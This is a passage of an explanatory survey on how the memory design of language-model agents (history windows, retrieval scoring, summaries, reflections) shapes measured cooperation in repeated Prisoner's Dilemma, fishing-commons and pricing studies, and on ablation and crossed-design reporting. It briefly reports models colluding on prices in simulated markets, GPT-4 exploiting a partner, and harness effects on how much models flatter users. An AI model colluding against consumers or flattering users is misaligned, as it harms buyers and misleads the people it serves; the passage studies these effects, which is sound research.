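# Memory ablations and reporting standards in studies of cooperation among AI agents

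## What memory means for a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model makes the decisions, while ordinary software sends the model its instructions, carries out its choices and keeps the records. Researchers place such agents in games, simulated markets and simulated commons (shared resources such as a fishing ground) to see whether they cooperate. Many of these studies end in a claim about the model, such as that it retaliates, manages resources sustainably or colludes. But the model is only part of what the researchers tested. The agent also has a memory, which somebody designed, and changing the memory alone can reverse the result.

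In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model from OpenAI, play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. In this game, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. The researchers varied how many past rounds each copy could see, up to 80. The model cooperated in 92.1% of decisions when it saw the last two rounds, but in only 20.6% when it saw the last eighty. A team that tested only the two-round window might describe the model as a trusting partner, while a team that tested only the eighty-round window might describe it as a defector. Each team would be attributing a disposition, meaning a stable tendency to respond in a certain way to a given situation, to the model alone, although it had measured the model together with a memory.

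This case is extreme. Of the six other models that Liu and colleagues tried in this game, five cooperated in every round at both settings, and Mistral-7B's cooperation rate fell only from 96.9% to 85.3%. Memory can therefore have a very large effect or almost none, and a team that tests only one setting cannot tell which is true of its agents.

### One decision, step by step

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), a framework for describing agents built on such models, calls the models "stateless" for this reason. Commercial services work the same way by default. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer guide for the Claude models, tells programmers to send the full conversation history with each request. A trial feature lets the service store the conversation between requests, but this only changes where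 the record is kept. The guide adds that programmers can write the model's earlier replies themselves. An agent's past is therefore whatever text the surrounding software supplies, and an experimenter can shorten, reword or invent it.

The model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, also hold knowledge, and *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* counts them as a kind of memory. Playing a game does not change the weights, so its events could affect them only if a developer later trained on the logs. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) note in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that the queries from their experiments are not added to the training data.

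Before round 41 of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the software has a log of both players' choices and payoffs from the first 40 rounds. It selects which rounds to include, such as the last two, and writes them out as text. Liu and colleagues use a short line for each round, with the round number, each player's action under a neutral label (A0 for cooperating, A1 for defecting) and the payoff. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) puts the same facts into a sentence of the form "you chose … opponent chose … payoff" and includes every earlier round. In some systems, a model or a piece of code then condenses the record or draws conclusions from it.

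The software then pastes the result into the prompt. In Liu and colleagues' template, the prompt also states the rules, the 99% chance of another round, and the goal of earning as much as possible in the long run. The model writes brief reasoning and ends with an action. The software reads the action, works out the payoffs, and adds them to the log, and round 42 begins. The template also states how many past rounds the agent can see, so the two imaginary teams would have changed a sentence of the instructions along with the history.

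Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, writes the cycle as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

In the first equation, the model π picks an action a from the current input x, its goals g, and what the reading function R retrieves from the memory M. In the second, the updating function U builds the next memory from the old one, the input, the action, the feedback o and the reward r. A claim about disposition is a claim about π, but an experimenter observes a, which also depends on R and M. The equations form a loop because each action enters the next memory, and Du warns that a single bad entry can do damage for many steps. In a repeated game, the bad entry might be one stray defection that stays in view for eighty rounds.

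### The parts of a memory

Five components turn up again and again. The examples come from an invented game that has reached round 41.

| Component | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| History window | Sets the number of past rounds the agent sees when it decides | With a window of 2, the prompt lists rounds 39 and 40 |
| Retrieval | Picks stored records by a score, so that old ones can return | A search for conflicts with Player 2 brings back rounds 7 and 22 |
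| Summarization | Replaces the detailed record with a shorter account | "Player 2 cooperated 31 times and defected 9 times" |
| Reflection | Has the model write a general conclusion from past events and stores it for later use | "Player 2 punishes a defection once and then forgives" |
| Notes | Carry text that the agent writes for its own later use | "Plan: cooperate next round; if Player 2 defects, defect once" |

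A summary can come from a few lines of code that count actions, in which case it is accurate, but a reflection always comes from a model and adds inferences that the log doesn't record. For example, after forty rounds of play, a model might infer that Player 2 forgives, and that sentence may stay in the agent's memory long after the rounds it was based on are no longer in its context.

An agent's memory configuration consists of the choices about how much of the past the agent sees, how the software selects and words it, and who rewrites it. These choices vary widely, even among studies of the same question. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) uses a window of 10 rounds, chosen after comparing a range of sizes. In studies of price setting, Fish and colleagues show each agent the last 100 periods and its own "plans and insights" from the period before. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026)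 also supplies up to 100 rounds, along with the agent's previous pricing plan. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) supplies 20 periods, plus a plan and an insight of at most 40 words each.

The window does not strictly limit what an agent can remember if the agent also keeps notes. Fish and colleagues point out that their agents can use notes to keep track of events older than 100 periods. An agent with a 20-period table can do the same, as long as the information fits into 80 words.

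Each time a model condenses its earlier summary, it tends to lose rare details, a problem Du calls summarization drift. His example is an assistant that handles 50 exchanges a day and condenses its history repeatedly over a week. An instruction from the first day never to touch a certain database may survive one round of condensing but be gone by the third. In a game, the rare detail could be an early betrayal or the only time a partner made peace, and losing it could make the same model look forgiving or stubborn.

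Du also classifies systems by whether memory is controlled by fixed rules (such as "summarize every ten turns"), by a model that chooses when to call memory functions, or by a model trained to make that choice. Under fixed rules with no rewriting, two models that have played the same rounds receive the same history. When the models write their own memories, their histories differ, and it becomes harder to separate the model from its memory.

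### The Generative Agents design

Much of this machinery comes from *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which filled a simulated village with 25 characters, all run by the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Each character needed to draw on more experience than a prompt could hold, so the software records everything the character perceives in a memory stream, a list of plain sentences with time stamps. Before each decision, the software scores every entry and copies as many of the top entries as fit into the prompt.

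The score combines three quantities. Recency starts high and is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the software last retrieved the entry. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the entry is new; it gave tidying a room a 2 and asking someone out on a date an 8. Relevance measures how close the entry's meaning is to the current situation. The software turns both texts into vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them. It rescales all three to run from 0 to 1 and adds them with equal weight.

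In a repeated game, this formula can favor an old betrayal over recent cooperation. The betrayal might score 0.1 for recency, 1.0 for importance and 0.9 for relevance, a total of 2.0. Last round's uneventful cooperation might score 1.0, 0.0 and 0.8, a total of 1.8. If the prompt has room for only one of these memories, the betrayal is included, and because retrieval resets its recency, it has an advantage at the next retrieval too. A good part of this outcome comes from the scoring rule and part from the model, which supplied the importance rating, but an observer could easily attribute it all to a grudge in the model.

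Reflection begins when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per simulated day. The software gives the model the latest 100 entries in the stream and prompts it for three broad questions that they could answer. It then retrieves entries for each question, prompts the model for general insights with references to the supporting entries, and stores the insights in the stream, where later reflections can build on them. The stream also holds plans for the day.

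Park and colleagues give an example in which changing an agent's memory, but not the model, changes its apparent preference. A student character called Klaus has to name one person to spend an hour with. With only raw observations in memory, he picks the dormitory neighbour he meets most often, though the two never really talk. When his memory also includes reflections, he picks Maria, who shares his interest in research.

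Most retrieval-based memories still use this design's scoring scheme, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026). The best-known simulated commons, described next, also uses the design.

### Three settings

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who both cooperate usually get 3 points each per round, and two who both defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Studies change these payoffs but keep their order; Liu and colleagues use 300, 200, 100 and 0. In any single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both score less if both defect than if both cooperate, which makes the game a social dilemma. When the game is repeated, defecting on a cooperative partner gains 2 points now but loses 2 in every later round of mutual defection. This deters defection only if the players don't know which round is last. When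 they do know, as in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), two strictly rational players would defect throughout.

A player retaliates if it defects because the other player did. Retaliation appears in the data as more defection after a partner defects than after a partner cooperates, so a player that always defects is not retaliating. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* pairs GPT-4 with a programmed partner that defects once and cooperates afterward. A single defection in reply is tit-for-tat, while defection for the rest of the game is much less forgiving. An agent with a memory window of zero cannot retaliate in either way, whatever its disposition, because it has no record of its partner's defection.

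The shared resource comes from Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, whose simulation goes by the name GovSim. Five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches in private, the software reveals all the catches, and the agents talk. Then the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100. If the stock falls below 5 tons it is gone for good. A run, meaning one complete simulation from start to finish, lasts at most 12 months. (Two further versions, with a pasture and a polluted river, have the same arithmetic.)

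The sustainable catch is the largest one that lets the stock grow back to its previous level. For a full lake, that is 50 tons, or 10 per agent. Taking even slightly more each month eventually empties the lake. If every agent takes 12 tons, the stock falls from 100 tons to 40 and recovers to 80. The next month it falls to 20 and recovers to 40. In the third month the agents want 60 tons and empty the lake.

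Piatti and colleagues count a run as a survival if the resource lasts all 12 months. A group that never fished would meet that criterion, so they also measure efficiency (the total catch as a share of the best possible catch), how equally the agents shared the catch, and how often they took too much.

In repeated price setting, rival sellers each choose a price, see everyone's prices and their own sales, and choose again. Fish and colleagues run this for 300 periods. With two sellers and their main settings, seller 1 sells

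q₁ = 100 · exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

units at a cost of 1 each, so a cheaper product sells more without taking the whole market. Two prices serve as yardsticks. At the competitive price, about 1.47, neither seller can gain by moving alone. At the monopoly price, about 1.92, the two together earn the most they can. Each seller makes roughly 22 at the first and 34 at the second. If one stays at 1.92 and the other cuts to 1.65, the cutter makes about 41 and the loyal seller 19. Those four profits stand in the same order as 5, 3, 1 and 0, so this is the Prisoner's Dilemma again with finer steps.

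Fish and colleagues define collusion broadly, as prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without being designed to. Economists who study cartels also look for a scheme of reward and punishment, in which sellers answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own and so make cutting unprofitable. A price series is enough to identify collusion in the broad sense, but the strict sense concerns how sellers respond to the past, and therefore how much of it they can see.

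### What an ablation isolates

An ablation is an experiment that removes or disables one part of a system and leaves everything else unchanged. In a memory ablation, that part belongs to the system's memory. Comparing two finished systems, by contrast, may not isolate the effect of any one part. If an agent with GPT-4, a 100-period table and written plans charges more than an agent with Llama, a 20-period table and no plans, the two differ in at least three ways, and the comparison can't show which difference caused the price gap.

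Piatti and colleagues provide a clear example of an ablation, though they removed conversation rather than memory. They reran the four models that had sustained the resource in more than a tenth of runs, this time without the monthly discussion. Overuse rose by 22%. The models, rules and instructions were unchanged, so the increase came from removing the discussion.

Researchers can remove a component before a simulation starts or after it has run, and the two designs measure different effects. Piatti and colleagues ran new simulations without the component, so each changed decision could affect all the later ones. Park and colleagues ran their full system for two simulated days, froze what each character had stored, and then cut off access to reflections, plans or observations while the characters answered interview questions. They found that each of these made the answers more believable.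 They chose this design because separate simulations would have drifted into different states and become hard to compare, and they expected it to understate the true effect.

In the controlled evaluation, every character had reflection throughout the 48 simulated hours and lost it only for the interview. Du nevertheless cites this experiment as showing that characters without reflection became repetitive within that time.

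It is also hard to change an agent's memory while keeping everything else the same. Cutting a window from eighty rounds to two removes 78 rounds of evidence about the partner, but it also makes the prompt much shorter, and either change could affect the model's behavior. In self-play, where all agents share one model and one memory configuration, the cut changes the partner too. The 92.1% and the 20.6% therefore describe two pairs of players with separate histories, and part of the gap may come from how the players in each pair influenced each other over the course of play.

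## Theory: what behaviour can reveal about a model when memory is limited

### An agent as two functions

Du's equations separate reading a memory from updating it. To work out what an experiment can show about a model, a coarser split is enough. Let h be the full history of a game, with every move in order. The memory, f, turns h into the text m that goes into the prompt, and the model, π, picks an action a after reading m:

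m = f(h)

a ~ π(m)

The sign ~ means the model may choose partly at random, so π(m) is a set of probabilities, such as 90% for cooperating and 10% for defecting. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe agents with nearly the same formula in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, and call the software around the model its harness.

An observer sees h and then a, which is the combined behavior of f and π, and different pairs can behave identically. Suppose one model has a one-round window and defects whenever its record contains a defection by its partner. A second model has an eighty-round window but copies whatever its partner did in the latest round. Both play tit-for-tat in every situation, so no amount of play can distinguish them. But with an eighty-round window, the first model would punish a single defection for eighty rounds.

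*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a similar result about people. A person's behaviour depends on what they want (a reward function) and on how they turn wants into actions (a planner, which includes all their biases). Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output that behaviour. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because some absurd pairs of planner and reward function are among the simplest, such as one in which a person wants, at every moment, exactly what they are doing.

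The ambiguity is easier to resolve for AI agents than for people. Experimenters can't swap out a person's planner, but they wrote the agent's f, can log every m, and can feed the model any text they like. The ambiguity is therefore a serious problem only when a study records just the moves. However, logs don't show how a model would respond to text it was never given. For example, a thousand runs with a two-round window don't show how the model would respond to eighty rounds.

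Memory also limits what a model can respond to. If f turns two histories into the same text, then π(f(h₁)) = π(f(h₂)) for any π. The summary "Player 2 cooperated 31 times and defected 9 times", for example, fits 273,438,880 different sequences of forty rounds. A model that receives only this summary, however capable, cannot treat a partner who defected in the first nine rounds differently from one who defected in the last nine.

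The same counting shows how little a short window tests. If the prompt lists only the moves, a one-round window allows four records: both players cooperated, both defected, only the model cooperated, or only the other player did. The test can therefore reveal only the model's probability of cooperating after each of these four records. Two rounds allow 16 records and five rounds allow 1,024.

A difference in behaviour is more informative than its absence. If an agent reliably cooperates after one history and defects after another, its memory preserved a difference between the two histories and the model responded to it. If the agent acts the same way after both, either the model does not respond to the difference or the difference was missing from its prompt. Researchers who report that an agent forgives early betrayals therefore have to show that those betrayals were still in the prompt.

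### One rule and three characters

Two agents follow the same rule. Each defects if the other player defected anywhere in the visible window, and otherwise cooperates. After nine rounds of mutual cooperation, agent A defects once by accident. In the table, C stands for cooperating and D for defecting, and A's move is listed first.

| Round | Window 0 | Window 1 | Window 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (accident) | D C | D C | D C |
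| 11 | C C | C D | C D |
| 12 | C C | D C | D D |
| 13 | C C | C D | D D |
| 14 | C C | D C | D D |

With a window of 0, neither agent has any record of the accident, and cooperation resumes at once. With a window of 1, B retaliates in round 11. In round 12, B sees only A's cooperation in round 11 and cooperates again, but A sees B's retaliation and defects. The two take turns defecting from then on, so half of their moves are cooperative.

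With a window of 2, round 11 is the same. But in round 12, B still sees the accident as well as A's later cooperation, so B defects again, while A defects in response to B's defection in round 11. From then on, each agent always sees a recent defection by the other, so both defect permanently. Any longer window gives the same result. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each agent earns 3 points per round in the first case, an average of 2.5 in the second and 1 in the third.

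An observer who knew only the moves of three agents with the same disposition but different memory windows might describe an unconditional cooperator, a tit-for-tat player and a player who never forgives. The third agent does forgive, however. If a scripted partner defects once and then always cooperates, this agent defects for exactly as many rounds as its window holds and then cooperates again, so the length of its retaliation measures the window. Short games hide this return to cooperation. Liu and colleagues note that most earlier work on language models in repeated games ran for no more than about ten rounds. If the partner's one defection comes in the first of ten rounds, any window of nine or more produces defection to the end.

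A longer window does not always make agents harsher. Agents could instead follow the rule "defect if the other player defected in more than half of the visible rounds". With a window of 1, this is tit-for-tat again, and the two agents take turns defecting after an accident, as before. With a window of 3, one defection is too few to trigger a reply, so cooperation resumes at once. A model that follows this rule and one that follows the earlier rule would look identical in a study with a one-round window. In a study with a three-round window, a pair following the earlier rule would settle at 0% cooperation after one accident, and a pair following this rule would settle at 100%.

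Real models are much less regular than this, and the example can't show which rule, if any, a given model resembles. But it does show that memory can have a large effect without hidden hostility, confusion over long prompts or a change in disposition.

### What a longer memory can gain against tit-for-tat

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) is best known for showing that one player can force an unfair division of the winnings. An appendix shows that when two players repeat the same game indefinitely and one of them uses only the last round, the other player can get any payoff that a longer memory would allow with a strategy that also uses only the last round.

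To see why, split the past into H₀, the recent part that both players remember, and H₁, the older part that only the second player remembers. The forgetful player's move depends on H₀ alone. Once H₀ is given, that move is therefore unrelated to anything the other player does because of H₁. Now replace the long-memory strategy with its average over the older histories, weighted by how often each one occurs:

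P(y | H₀) = Σ P(y | H₀, H₁) · P(H₁ | H₀)

Here y is the second player's move and the sum runs over all H₁. The averaged strategy uses only H₀, but it produces each combination of moves as often as the original strategy does. The scores are therefore the same, because they depend only on these frequencies. Suppose a player counts the rounds that follow mutual cooperation and defects on every tenth one. A partner who remembers only one round cannot distinguish this player from one who defects with a 10% chance after each round of mutual cooperation. Press and Dyson describe the switch between two such strategies as undetectable to the player with the shorter memory.

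Tit-for-tat responds only to the other player's previous move, and researchers like it as a test partner because it is simple and well understood. With the usual payoffs, the best long-run plan against it is to always cooperate, which earns 3 points per round, compared with 2.5 for alternating and 1 for constant defection. This plan needs no memory. So if an agent's long-run score against tit-for-tat falls as its memory window grows, the loss comes from what the model does with the longer text, since the extra history doesn't change the best reply.

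A longer record could also raise the score, because the theorem compares strategies but doesn't cover how an agent finds them. A language model doesn't know at the start that its partner plays tit-for-tat, and a longer record may help it work this out. But the score can't exceed 3 points per round in the long run, and an agent that always cooperated would reach that with no record. A test against tit-for-tat is therefore a poor way to find out whether a model can use a long memory.

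A better partner for that purpose is one whose behavior depends on more than one round. Suppose the partner defects only after three defections in a row. An agent that repeatedly defects twice and then cooperates earns (5 + 5 + 3)/3, or about 4.3 points per round. Without a round counter in the prompt, the agent has to see two past rounds to follow this pattern.

The result also does not apply to self-play, where lengthening the window lengthens both players' memories. In the worked example, a longer window cut each agent's earnings from 3 to 1. The result does not cover a player who meets many partners either. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, found that optimized strategies with longer memories can outperform one-round strategies against several opponents. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces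 cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, simulated evolving populations with 164 strategies and found that players with long memories and sophisticated behavior outperformed many that do well in two-player games. One plausible reason is that a player with many partners needs to work out which kind it is facing.

### Players who remember different amounts

In most evolutionary models, all players have the same memory capacity, and cooperation then becomes more likely as players remember more. *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* reaches this conclusion after extending the mathematics to groups and to memories of any length. In *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when capacities differ. They compared players who remember both players' last moves, only the partner's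 last move, or nothing. In each round, a player can give up some of its own payoff to give the partner a benefit of 1. Occasionally, one player tries a random new strategy that its memory allows, and is more likely to keep it if it earns a higher payoff.

When the cost was 0.2 and players responded strongly to payoffs, two players with the full one-round memory earned 0.478 each, while two who remembered only the partner's move earned 0.382 each. But when one player of each kind met, the one with less memory earned slightly more, 0.402 against 0.377. Schmid and colleagues call the general pattern a memory dilemma because everybody would do best if all had the larger memory, yet a player with a smaller one can invade. Their explanation is that a larger memory allows more strategies, most of which cooperate some of the time. A player with fewer options is quicker to happen on an extreme strategy,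 such as defecting almost always, which is an advantage when cooperation is hard to sustain.

A smaller memory is not always an advantage. Players with the larger memory won when cooperating meant giving up little and players responded very strongly to payoffs. The players in these models also learn by trial and error over many games, whereas a language model's weights stay fixed while it plays, so the numbers don't carry over to language models. The contrast between like and unlike pairs is still a useful warning, because the ranking of two memories in self-play can reverse when players with those memories face each other.

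Some studies compare agents with people, whose memory is limited in a different way. *Is Cooperative Memory Special?* describes an experiment by Stevens and colleagues in which participants saw a series of simulated partners cooperate or not, and later tried to recall each partner's latest move. They got 10% to 24% of these wrong, and did worse when they had seen more partners in the meantime. Based on simulations, error rates this high would probably have prevented cooperation from evolving through tit-for-tat. A follow-up with ten partners raised the penalty for forgetting a defection, and also tested memory for a neutral fact (whether each person had read the newspaper) instead of cooperation. Neither change affected accuracy.

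People have an f too, but it loses information at random and nobody can log it. An agent with a verbatim record of a hundred rounds doesn't forget in this way. If it retaliates more than human players do, the record, rather than temperament, may explain part of the difference. The size of this effect is uncertain because the error rates come from people who were tracking at least five partners at once, and someone who plays a single partner presumably remembers the last move much better.

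Human studies also give mixed results on whether more memory helps. According to Schmid and colleagues, people who have to memorize something else during a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma play more simply and earn less. Liu and colleagues cite work by Ma and colleagues in which too long a memory reduced cooperation among people.

### Crossing models with memories

An experiment can separate the contributions of model and memory if it tests every model under every memory configuration. This is a crossed design. Write Y for the cooperation rate in one run with model i, memory configuration j and run number k:

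Yᵢⱼₖ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + (αβ)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

- μ is the overall mean.
- αᵢ is the model effect, or how far model i lies above or below the overall mean when averaged over all the memories.
- βⱼ is the memory effect, the same quantity for memory j averaged over all the models.
- (αβ)ᵢⱼ is the interaction effect, which belongs to this particular pairing. It is a single quantity, not a product.
- εᵢⱼₖ is the noise that makes one run differ from the next.

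Here are invented cooperation rates for two models and two windows, each averaged over enough runs to make the noise negligible.

| | 2-round window | 80-round window | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Model B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Average | 80% | 40% | 60% |

The overall mean is 60 and both model effects are zero. The memory effect is +20 for the short window and −20 for the long one, so with no interaction both models would score 80 with the short window and 40 with the long one. Model A actually scores 90 and 30, and Model B scores 70 and 50, so the interaction effects are +10 and −10 for A and −10 and +10 for B. A team that used only the short window would report that A is more cooperative by 20 points, while a team that used only the long window would report the same lead for B.

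Both teams could have been scrupulous about treating the models alike. Under one memory configuration j, the expected difference between the models is

(α_A − α_B) + ((αβ)_Aj − (αβ)_Bj)

The memory effect βⱼ has dropped out, which is what people mean when they say that a common memory makes a comparison fair, but the interaction effects remain. In the short-window column, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 10 − (−10) = 20, so the whole gap comes from interaction. More runs would reduce the noise but not the 20-point gap, and more models would only add rows to the same column.

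The interaction can also be measured as a difference of differences. When the window is lengthened, Model A loses 60 points and Model B loses 20. If the effects of model and memory were additive, the two losses would be equal. *Coding Agents Have Converged (2026)* applies this test to public results on 500 programming problems. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the harness epam-ai-run solved 95 more problems than the harness sweagent, but with Claude 4 Sonnet it solved only 51 more. Another pair of harnesses switched order when the model changed. A fixed correction for each harness therefore could not turn these scores into a ranking of models.

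Averages can hide such effects. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, once directly and once in each of three harnesses (also known as scaffolds). The type of harness explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes. But on a test of whether models flatter the user, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better with a harness that splits up a question and merges the partial answers.

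Interactions are hard to measure, so evidence for them deserves some suspicion. An interaction is a difference of differences, which combines the noise of four averages, and its standard error is about 1.4 times that of a difference between two. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 programming tasks, twice each. In six of nine comparisons, a pair of models swapped rank order between two harnesses, but three of those six swaps depend on a gap of half a percentage point, or one solved task in 200 attempts. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, ran four models in five harnesses on 156 simulated bank cases. One model ranked first when a second copy of it reviewed its actions and last when it had to search for the bank's rules, but the test for interaction fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07).

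One of Huyut's harnesses, which bears directly on memory, added eighty harmless entries of customer history to the prompt. Violations of the bank's rules rose from 9.6% to 11.1% of cases, but the ranking of the four models did not change. An interaction between model and harness therefore does not imply one between model and memory, and results about banking or programming may not apply to cooperation. Liu and colleagues provide direct evidence on social dilemmas. Cooperation fell with longer histories in 18 of their 28 pairings of model and game, but not in the other 10.

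The effects estimated in a crossed design are averages over the memory settings the researchers chose, so they can change with that choice. If the invented study had used windows of 2 and 5 instead of 2 and 80, Model A might have come out well ahead.

### Two ways to hold memory fixed

A team that tests all its models under one configuration may say that it held memory fixed. This can mean either that every model used the same software or that every model read the same text.

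When models use the same software, each plays its own games, and its record fills up with its own moves and its partners' replies. After a few rounds, no two models are given the same text, even if the memory is a plain window. If the models also write summaries, reflections or notes, the texts differ further because f now includes calls to π. A suspicious model, for example, may summarise the same events more suspiciously than another model would. This approach measures the total effect of replacing one model with another, including the effects of its earlier moves and its writing, but it can't show how much of that total comes from how the model reacts to a given record.

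With the same text, researchers show every model identical prompts drawn from a set of recorded histories and compare the choices. Any difference is then a difference in π, and the researchers can repeat each prompt until the noise is small. But the choices don't affect later rounds, so a model that would have prevented a feud by cooperating in round 3 gets no credit for it when it's shown a record of the feud in round 40. Some texts may also be ones the model would never have produced, such as a log in which "you" betrayed a loyal partner ten times. And if all the models read a summary that one of them wrote, the test doesn't measure how the others write summaries, which could matter a good deal in use.

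Studies outside games have begun to measure how much the choice of writer matters. *ContextFact (2026)* paired each of five models that wrote memories of long conversations with each of five models that used those memories to answer questions. Changing the reader moved accuracy by 6.8 to 8.1 percentage points, while changing the writer moved it by only 0.7 to 1.9. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 93.96% of questions correctly from its own memories and 93.57% from those of Qwen3.5-27B, a much weaker reader. *Memory Transfer Learning (2026)* found that the writer mattered somewhat more in programming tasks, where memories written by another model were better than none but a model's own worked best.

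These results suggest that giving every model the same text may do little harm when the memory consists of facts, but they are weaker support for doing so in games. Questions about a conversation have correct answers, so the writer only needs to record the facts accurately. Notes on a game can also include judgments, such as "Player 2 can't be trusted", and two models could reach opposite judgments from the same forty rounds without either getting a fact wrong. The writers in *ContextFact* also all started from the same conversations, whereas a model that writes notes on a game has usually helped to create the events it describes.

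Designs in between are possible. In *Learning on the Job (2026)*, one model builds a store of lessons, the researchers freeze it, and another model can search it but not add to it. This keeps the store identical in every trial and makes the trials independent of each other. The prompts can still differ, because two models may search for different things. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling? (2026)* separates the effect of a memory's text from the effect of the steps it leads to. In one condition, the agent reads advice from memory but works from a record of steps that it took without the advice. In another, it works from steps taken with the advice but no longer sees the advice. In several cases, one effect alone led to worse performance than no memory, while both together led to better performance. The two effects may therefore not add up to the total,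 so the result of a replay experiment can't simply be subtracted from that of a full one.

### The dispute over the unit of study

Researchers disagree about whether they should be studying the model's response to given text or the whole system that someone deploys.

One reason to study how a model responds to a given text is that the same model ends up in thousands of products, each with its own memory. A result about one combination of model and memory is of little use to anyone building another, and it goes out of date when a developer rewrites the summarizer. A good map from texts to choices would apply to all of these products, since developers could work out which texts their own memory produces and look up the model's response. It would also give an exact meaning to statements such as "this model retaliates". Zhang and colleagues accept that a deployed agent is always a model and a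 harness together, but argue that evaluations comparing models must still isolate the model's contribution if their rankings are to be about models.

Other evidence suggests that the model often matters most. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index (2026)* fitted one effect for each model and one for each harness across a large set of benchmarks, and the range of the model effects was 5.2 times as wide as that of the harness effects. But in the grid of Zhang and colleagues, scores varied 7.8 times as much between harnesses as between models. The two findings are compatible because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose three models with nearly equal scores on a public ranking, which keeps the variation between models small, while *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* covers models that differ widely. Its formula also has no interaction term, so it could not have detected a model that does unusually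 well in one harness.

The argument for studying the whole system is that nobody deploys π by itself. A customer, a competitor or a fishing community deals with the whole system, and if its parts interact, separate results for each part won't predict how it behaves. Huyut found that for two of the four models, changing the harness moved compliance more than any change of model within a harness did, and concludes that banks should validate model and harness as a pair. Gringras likewise concludes that each configuration needs its own safety test. The argument also applies to cooperation and collusion, since choices made at deployment can determine which price level agents settle on in simulated markets.

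Defenders of this view can add that nobody will complete the map from texts to choices, because there are far too many possible texts. Most of them will never occur in any product, and testing the deployed system concentrates effort on the ones that do. There is also no neutral setting for observing the model without a memory, because a window of 0 is itself a memory configuration.

Much of the disagreement depends on the size of the interaction effect between model and memory. If it is small, models rank the same way under every memory, and both approaches lead to the same conclusions. If it is large, the right approach depends on the claim being made. A regulator who wants to know whether a particular pricing agent will collude needs to test that agent with its actual memory, and to test it again when the memory changes. A researcher who writes that a model is forgiving needs to know how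 it responds to many different records of betrayal. A cooperation rate measured with one memory window and reported under the model's name alone is not enough for either purpose.

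## Experiments that change how much history agents see

Shortening the history window is the simplest memory ablation and provides most of the direct evidence about memory and cooperation. It is most relevant to claims about retaliation.

### Two early claims about retaliation

GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that defected once and then always cooperated, according to *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*. To check this result, the researchers reordered and renamed the options, changed the currency and the cover story, stated explicit goals, and lengthened the game. Joint cooperation stayed at 10% or below in all but two variants.

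None of these checks shortened the record of past rounds, so they can't distinguish a model that never forgives a defection from one that, like the agents in the worked example, punishes a defection for as long as it can see it.

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* reports a further check in which the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 defected in every round, which earned it the most points. Since it defected before any provocation, it was exploiting its partner. Some of the apparent grudge in the main experiment could also be exploitation, so "retaliates" may be the wrong word for that behavior.

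*Nicer Than Humans* varied the window only to choose a setting for its main experiment. Llama 2 played games of 100 rounds against an opponent that always defects, where the only sensible reply is to defect. It settled into defection within about 5 to 10 rounds, whether it saw the whole history or only the last ten rounds. With the ten-round window, it kept defecting. With the whole history, its cooperation soon rose again, and after about round 50 it cooperated fully. The researchers suspected that this was due to both a preference for positive-sounding options and difficulty with long prompts. Windows of around ten rounds produced the defection they expected, so they used ten for the rest of the study.

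In the main experiment, the opponents cooperated at random with a fixed probability, and the models saw a window of ten rounds of history. Against hostile opponents, Llama 2 retaliated often and seldom returned to cooperation. This result depends on the window size, because with the full history Llama 2 ended up cooperating unconditionally with the most hostile opponent possible. The choice of ten rounds wasn't neutral, since the researchers picked a setting at which the model did what theory recommends. Window size didn't change how Llama 3 or GPT-3.5 behaved in the preliminary test, so the claims about them are safer, although the researchers didn't repeat that test with random opponents.

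Agents with the ten-round window still had some information about older rounds, because the prompt included each player's running point total.

All four models are several generations old, so neither paper shows how current models behave. The two results also point in opposite directions, since a longer record could make GPT-4 look less forgiving but made Llama 2 forgive a partner that had done nothing to earn it.

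### From zero to eighty rounds

Liu and colleagues published a much larger sweep in May 2026. They tested seven openly available models in self-play across four games, with history windows of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds. Each game ran for up to 500 rounds, and they repeated each setting three times.

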